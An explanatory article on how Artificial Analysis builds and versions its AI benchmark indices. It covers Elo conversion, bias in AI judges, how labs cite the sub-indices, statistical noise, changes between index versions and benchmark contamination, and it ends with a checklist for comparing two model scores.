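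The marking has three parts. One checks the files against a list of pass-or-fail requirements. The other two compare pairs of submissions, one for quality of analysis and the other for presentation. Artificial Analysis turns the pass-or-fail results into head-to-head matches to combine all three parts in one Elo rating.

### The problem of AI judges

An AI judge may give higher scores to work that resembles its own, which would favour models from the same family. This was a risk in v4.0, when Gemini 3 Pro was the sole judge for GDPval-AA and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was among the models in the index. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still ranked highest on GDPval-AA, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Any bias was too weak to put Google's model on top, but it could still have raised its rating.

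Artificial Analysis responded by using a panel of three judges from different labs, starting with v4.1. For AA-Briefcase's paired comparisons, the judges are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The company draws one of them for each comparison, and that judge alone decides the result.

This helps, because a Claude judge now scores about a third of a Claude model's comparisons instead of all or none of them. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a related judge on the panel, while DeepSeek, Meta and other developers have none. If judges do favour their own families, the panel spreads the advantage among three labs without removing it. This bias would affect the τ benchmarks and AutomationBench-AA less, since their scores depend mainly on the final state of a database or an app.

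### From an Elo rating to index points

In index points, the conversion that Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Briefcase is as follows, with the fraction kept between 0 and 1:

Points = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2,000

| AA-Briefcase Elo | Result before the limits | Points | Contribution to the Intelligence Index at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.75 |
| 1,500 | 0.50 | 50 | 7.5 |
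| 2,000 | 0.75 | 75 | 11.25 |
| 2,600 | 1.05 | 100 | 15 |

GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort anchors the Elo scale at 1,000. A score of 50 points means that a model is rated 500 Elo points above GPT-5.5 (medium), not that it solved half the tasks. The score also depends on the company's choice of 500 and 2,000 for converting ratings to points. A narrower range would have given AA-Briefcase more influence on the ranking without changing its official weight.

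Each 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase add 5 points to the component score and 0.75 to the Intelligence Index. When v4.2 came out, Artificial Analysis put GPT-6 Astra about 85 Elo points above GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase. That gap equals 4.25 component points and accounts for about 0.6 points of Astra's four-point lead on the Intelligence Index. In an Agentic Index that followed the v4.2 category, AA-Briefcase would have had half the weight, and the same gap would have added about 2.1 points.

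The company freezes the rating it uses in the Intelligence Index when it adds a model. As Raschka points out, the published AA-Briefcase rating can change afterwards, so a calculation from the current rating may not match the official total. The formula also doesn't apply to GDPval-AA, whose scale has a different fixed point.

### What to use for agentic work now

The category closest to Agents is Knowledge Work, which makes up a quarter of the current Intelligence Index, but a Knowledge Work score is not a continuation of the Agentic Index. Knowledge Work consists of AA-Briefcase (15% of the index), AutomationBench-AA (5%) and GDP.pdf (5%). GDP.pdf is not agentic, since the model reads long professional documents and answers in one turn, without tools. Terminal-based agentic tasks count towards the Coding and Science categories instead.

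Artificial Analysis' *Indexes* also lists six scores for professional fields: Finance & Accounting, Strategy & Ops, Legal, Healthcare & Medical, Engineering, and Economics. Artificial Analysis sets their weights by how often each ability comes up in the field's real tasks. Strategy & Ops comes closest to the old Agentic Index, with these weights:

- AutomationBench-AA: 35%
- AA-Briefcase: 30%
- Business knowledge, from the company's factual test AA-Omniscience: 25%
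- GDP.pdf: 5%
- Avoiding invented facts, also from AA-Omniscience: 5%

The two agentic benchmarks make up 65% of that index but only 30% of the Legal Index, where knowledge of the law makes up another 30%. The professional indexes have their own version numbers, and Artificial Analysis leaves a model's score blank if any required result is missing.

Individual benchmarks are the best place to start when comparing a model that has an old Agentic Index score with a new model. Artificial Analysis still runs τ³-Banking on new models, although a grader update in August 2026 separates the earliest results from later ones. GDPval-AA also continues as a separate test, and its current ratings place models on one scale.

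## Comparing models with these scores: who uses them, and the mistakes to avoid

Most people who cite Artificial Analysis cite the Intelligence Index or a single benchmark. The sub-indices appeared less often in announcements and commentary.

### Labs, platforms and commentators

OpenAI used the Coding Index to promote GPT-5.5. Its April 2026 release post, *Introducing GPT-5.5*, claimed the best performance on the index at half the cost of competing models. According to MEO Advisors, GPT-5.5 still ranked first on 7 June with 59.1, but second place went to OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 with 57.2. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 arrives with advanced agentic coding and computer use* attributed the claim to the "Coding Agent Index", which Artificial Analysis did not launch until May. Neowin may have confused the names, or OpenAI may have changed its wording later.

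By July, OpenAI was citing the Coding Agent Index. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a score of 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 77.2 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It also put Sol one point behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI included the version of each index (v1.1 and v4.1). The two indices were the only Artificial Analysis composites among about 40 results, most of which came from single benchmarks.

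Sol's lead depended heavily on the choice of components. In the same table, Sol beat Fable 5 by 3.0 points on DeepSWE, a test of long engineering tasks, but trailed by 15.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of work on real codebases. In June, Artificial Analysis had replaced its own selection of hard SWE-Bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE. If it had kept that selection, and Sol had also trailed by 15.4 points there, Sol would have been about three points behind on the index instead of 2.8 ahead. This rough estimate assumes that the three components counted equally.

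Cost claims vary too. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), published on the same day, put Sol's cost on the Intelligence Index at about a third of Fable 5's, while OpenAI estimated about half. Artificial Analysis had evaluated the model before release with OpenAI's cooperation, and Sol's Coding Agent Index score came from Codex, OpenAI's own harness. On 9 July, OpenAI put Sol's cost on the Coding Agent Index about one third below Fable 5's. By 29 July, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) claimed it was less than half of Fable 5's.

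It is unclear whether xAI promoted Grok 4 in July 2025 with first places on the Coding and Math Indices. The launch was a livestream, and the software developer Willison (2026) could not find a written version of xAI's results, so he quoted Artificial Analysis's headline score of 73 instead. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported the model's first place on the Intelligence Index. Grok 4 may also have come first on the Coding Index, but this can't be confirmed from the component scores. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, it beat several leading models on LiveCodeBench but came behind OpenAI's o4-mini (high) on SciCode.

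Willison's later posts follow the same pattern, citing the Intelligence Index for Qwen 3.8 27B and a τ²-Bench Telecom score for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Platforms spread the sub-indices more widely. The Nous Research catalogue uses the same data format as OpenRouter, with no field for mathematics. It lists one set of scores per model, although a model can have several reasoning settings. Its intelligence scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 match those Artificial Analysis measured at "max" and "xhigh" effort, but the catalogue's default for both models is "medium". A developer who picks a model by its score and keeps the default will therefore get a different configuration from the one tested.

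Readers can also date an unlabelled score by matching the scores around it to labelled ones and checking which models the catalogue lists. The catalogue gives Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 intelligence scores of 59.9, 55.7 and 54.8, the same figures that OpenAI labelled v4.1. Its newest model dates from 24 June and it doesn't include GPT-5.6, so the copy is probably from late June or early July 2026. The entry with a coding index of 68.8 is Z.ai's GLM 5.2, and that score almost certainly comes from v4.1 too.

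### Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026

In early June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index but lower on the Coding Index. The table gives their scores shortly before and after v4.1 came out on 16 June.

| Model and date | Intelligence Index | Coding Index | Agentic Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 7 June (v4.0) | 61.4 | 56.7 | Not listed |
| GPT-5.5, 7 June (v4.0) | 60.2 | 59.1 | Not listed |
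| Opus 4.8, after the change (v4.1) | 55.7 | 74.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.5, after the change (v4.1) | 54.8 | 74.9 | 44.9 |

The first two rows come from MEO Advisors and the other two from Nous Research. Artificial Analysis (2026) confirmed the v4.0 intelligence scores on 28 May, when it scored Opus 4.8 at 61.4, or 1.2 points ahead of GPT-5.5.

That announcement gave no Coding Index scores, but it allows a partial check. Opus 4.8 had gained 6.8 points over Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench Hard, while its SciCode score was roughly flat. MEO Advisors puts Opus 4.8 4.2 points ahead of Opus 4.7 on the Coding Index. Under the v4.0 formula, which counts Terminal-Bench Hard twice, the SciCode change must have been:

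(3 × 4.2) − (2 × 6.8) = −1.0

A one-point drop fits "roughly flat", so the tracker's figures for the two Opus models look reliable. GPT-5.5's 59.1 has no similar check.

These scores are weak evidence that Opus 4.8 was the better general model and GPT-5.5 the better programmer. GPT-5.5's lead of 2.4 points on the Coding Index is equivalent to 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench Hard, or about five successful attempts out of 132. Opus 4.8 led by less than a point on the Intelligence Index but cost 80% more. Under v4.1, Artificial Analysis put it at $1.78 per task and GPT-5.5 at $0.99.

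### How large a gap can arise by chance

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that someone could have written. With another 44 terminal tasks of the same kind, each model would have scored somewhat differently. The standard error estimates the typical size of that chance variation. For a benchmark with n pass-or-fail tasks and a pass rate of p, a simple estimate is:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

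The estimate is largest at a pass rate of 50%. The table uses that rate and the task counts from Artificial Analysis.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Value of one task | Standard error at a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 44 | 2.3 points | 7.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 1.5 points | 6.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 1.1 points | 5.3 points |
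| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 0.8 points | 4.4 points |

FrontierCode gives partial credit, so its figure is approximate.

A comparison is more precise when both models attempt the same tasks. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that effect. Only the tasks on which the models' results differ affect the gap.

Suppose that, of the 44 tasks, models A and B both solve 20 and both fail 14, while A alone solves six and B alone solves four. A scores 59.1% and B scores 54.5%. Because they attempted the same tasks, the standard error of the 4.5-point gap is about 7.2 points, compared with about 10.6 if they had attempted separate sets. The gap is still smaller than its standard error.

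GPT-5.5's lead of 2.4 points on the v4.0 Coding Index is too small to show which model was better at coding. Terminal-Bench Hard made up two thirds of the index, so a standard error of 7.2 points on it becomes 4.8 points on the index, before any error from SciCode. The lead is half of that, and a common rule of thumb is to look for a gap of at least two standard errors. An exact test would need both models' results on every task. GPT-5.5 still led under v4.1, but this is only weak support because the gap shrank to 0.6 points and SciCode probably counted in both versions.

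Most people who read a coding score want to know how a model will do on other coding tasks, and repeating each task helps them only partly. Repeats reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, such as whether the model chooses a good approach, but they don't add new kinds of task. If luck accounted for 40% of the variance on Terminal-Bench Hard, three attempts per task would reduce the standard error from 7.5 points to about 6.5, and unlimited attempts would reduce it to 5.8. Repeats are much more useful to someone who cares only about those 44 tasks, because luck is then the only source of error.

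AIME 2025 shows the same limit more clearly. Ten attempts per problem made the scores quite stable, but there were still only 30 problems, so the simple formula gives a standard error of about 3 points at a pass rate of 97%. GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Flash Preview by 99.0% to 97.0%, a difference of six attempts out of 300. One model's trouble with a single problem could account for all six. A Math Index based on AIME 2025 alone had the same weakness.

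Some gaps were large enough to be informative. On 7 June, xAI's Grok 4.3 led OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini by 53.2 to 48.9 on the Intelligence Index but trailed it by 41.0 to 51.5 on the Coding Index. The 10.5-point coding gap is equivalent to solving seven more terminal tasks in every attempt, and is about twice the 4.8-point error in the example above. This is decent evidence that the smaller model was better at this kind of coding. The evidence would be stronger if someone had picked the pair in advance, since searching 82 models will turn up some large reversals by chance.

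### When the index changes but the model doesn't

Between 7 June and the Nous Research copy, Opus 4.8 gained 17.6 points on the Coding Index and GPT-5.5 gained 15.8, while their Intelligence Index scores fell by 5.7 and 5.4 points. The models were the same releases, so the changes almost certainly came from the new index version.

The direction of a change can also mislead. Coding scores rose sharply with the new Terminal-Bench version, even though Artificial Analysis described its tasks as harder and more realistic. One likely reason is that Terminal-Bench Hard used only a hard subset of tasks, while version 2.1 had a fuller range and allowed more steps. The corrected instructions may also have helped. The composite scores do not separate these effects.

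Trackers show similar jumps at the top of the rankings. The highest Coding Index score rose from 59 in June to about 82 in October. GPT-5.5's score rose by almost 16 points without a new release, so the change in the index's components can explain roughly two thirds of the increase in the top score. Fable 5 had already reached 76.5 in the Nous Research copy. Newer models may account for some or all of the rest.

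By contrast, the highest Agentic Index score fell from 77.8 in June to 58.0 in October, though agentic ability probably did not decline. Fable 5, which led the Intelligence Index under v4.1, had an agentic score of only 52.8 in the Nous Research copy, so most of the drop seems to have come with v4.1. Artificial Analysis had just replaced τ²-Bench Telecom and changed the scale of GDPval-AA. But no model has a confirmed Agentic Index score from both before and after the change, so the evidence is weaker than for coding. The later rise from 52.8 to 58.0 could come from better models, further changes to the index, or both.

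GDPval-AA shows why the gap between two models is safer to compare than their individual scores. On 28 May, Opus 4.8 had an Elo rating of 1,890 and GPT-5.5 had 1,769. Under the new version in June, they had 1,638 and 1,531. By 9 July, OpenAI was listing them at 1,600 and 1,494. Opus 4.8's rating had fallen 290 points in six weeks, but its lead had only shrunk from 121 points to 106.

### Rebuilding a coding score today

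Raschka has a simple method for calculating a coding score from current results. He divides the v5.0 weights of FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) by the coding category's total of 25%:

Coding score = 0.6 × FrontierCode 2.0 + 0.4 × Terminal-Bench 4.0

A model with 12.5% on FrontierCode and 28.5% on Terminal-Bench, for example, would score 7.5 + 11.4 = 18.9. That happens to be the coding score Raschka gives for Mistral Large 4, though the two component scores here are invented. His full profile of the model, from 2 November 2026, is:

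- Knowledge Work: 40.6
- Coding: 18.9
- Science: 13.0
- General: 31.7

The average of the four is 26.05, close to the official total of 26.0. The gap can be larger for other models because the official total uses the frozen AA-Briefcase rating.

Mistral Large 4's Knowledge Work score depends mostly on a converted Elo rating, while its Coding score is an average of results on difficult programming tasks. The profile therefore does not show that the model is twice as good at office work as at coding. A low score may just mean that the tests in that category are harder. Comparing the model's Coding score with another model's Coding score from the same version of the index is more informative.

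By the formula above, this coding score has a standard error of about 3.6 points at a 50% pass rate, compared with about 5 for the v4.0 Coding Index, because it uses more tasks. Its main drawback is limited coverage. Only 17 of the gallery's 110 entries had even one profile category on 2 November, and Raschka leaves the coding score blank if either component is missing.

### Narrow coverage and tuning to the tests

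Critics object that scores like these cover too little. The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text tasks, and the sub-indices were narrower still. Only two of the 44 tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, which was part of the Coding Index, had SWE-bench in their names, a well-known test of fixing bugs in existing software. A programmer who maintains a large codebase had little reason to expect the Coding Index to predict how useful a model would be.

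The scores also don't measure which models people prefer to use. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* contrasts GPT-5.5's lead on the Intelligence Index with its results on LMArena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Claude Opus models held the top places there in several categories, including code, while GPT-5.5 was outside the top five in most categories. These votes do measure preference, though people may choose a pleasant answer over a correct one.

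Labs may also tune their models to well-known tests. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) called the model's perfect AIME score a red flag because copies of AIME 2025 questions were already online. This source is a brief summary of a talk show, and online copies do not prove that xAI trained on them. But the risk was already public when Artificial Analysis added AIME 2025 to the Intelligence Index a month later. Even without seeing the answers, a lab can tune a model to a test by training it on many similar tasks, which may raise its score more than its general ability.

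Labs can be selective about which results they publish, too. In *GPT-5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a complaint from the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had given SWE-Bench Pro little prominence because GPT-5.5 did badly on it. OpenAI's own July table supports the claim that GPT-5.5 did badly, listing it at 59.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 77.8%. A fixed set of tests run by an outside company is a good remedy, even if the set is narrow.

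Artificial Analysis responds to concerns about gaming by using more private tests. It doubled their share of the Intelligence Index in v4.2 and planned to increase it further in v5. The private material consisted of AA-Briefcase, the factual test AA-Omniscience and the solutions to CritPt, a physics benchmark. This should make memorising answers much harder, but it did little to protect coding scores because none of that material was in the coding category. The company's methodology even lists the names of the 44 Terminal-Bench Hard tasks.

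Outsiders can't check a private test's questions for errors, and testing a proprietary model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Private tests are still an improvement over public ones, because a lab that sees a question doesn't automatically get the answer or the marking scheme.

### A checklist for comparing two scores

- Check that both scores come from the same minor version of the same index. For an undated copy, look for a model whose Intelligence Index score under a known version matches exactly.
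- Note the date of each score, since graders and Elo ratings can change within a version.
- Compare the reasoning settings, and the harness for agentic tasks. The settings should also match the ones you plan to use.
- Look up the components. If they don't resemble your work, use a single benchmark that does.
- Convert the gap into tasks. A lead worth one or two tasks is too small to decide between models, so choose on price, speed or a trial with your own work.
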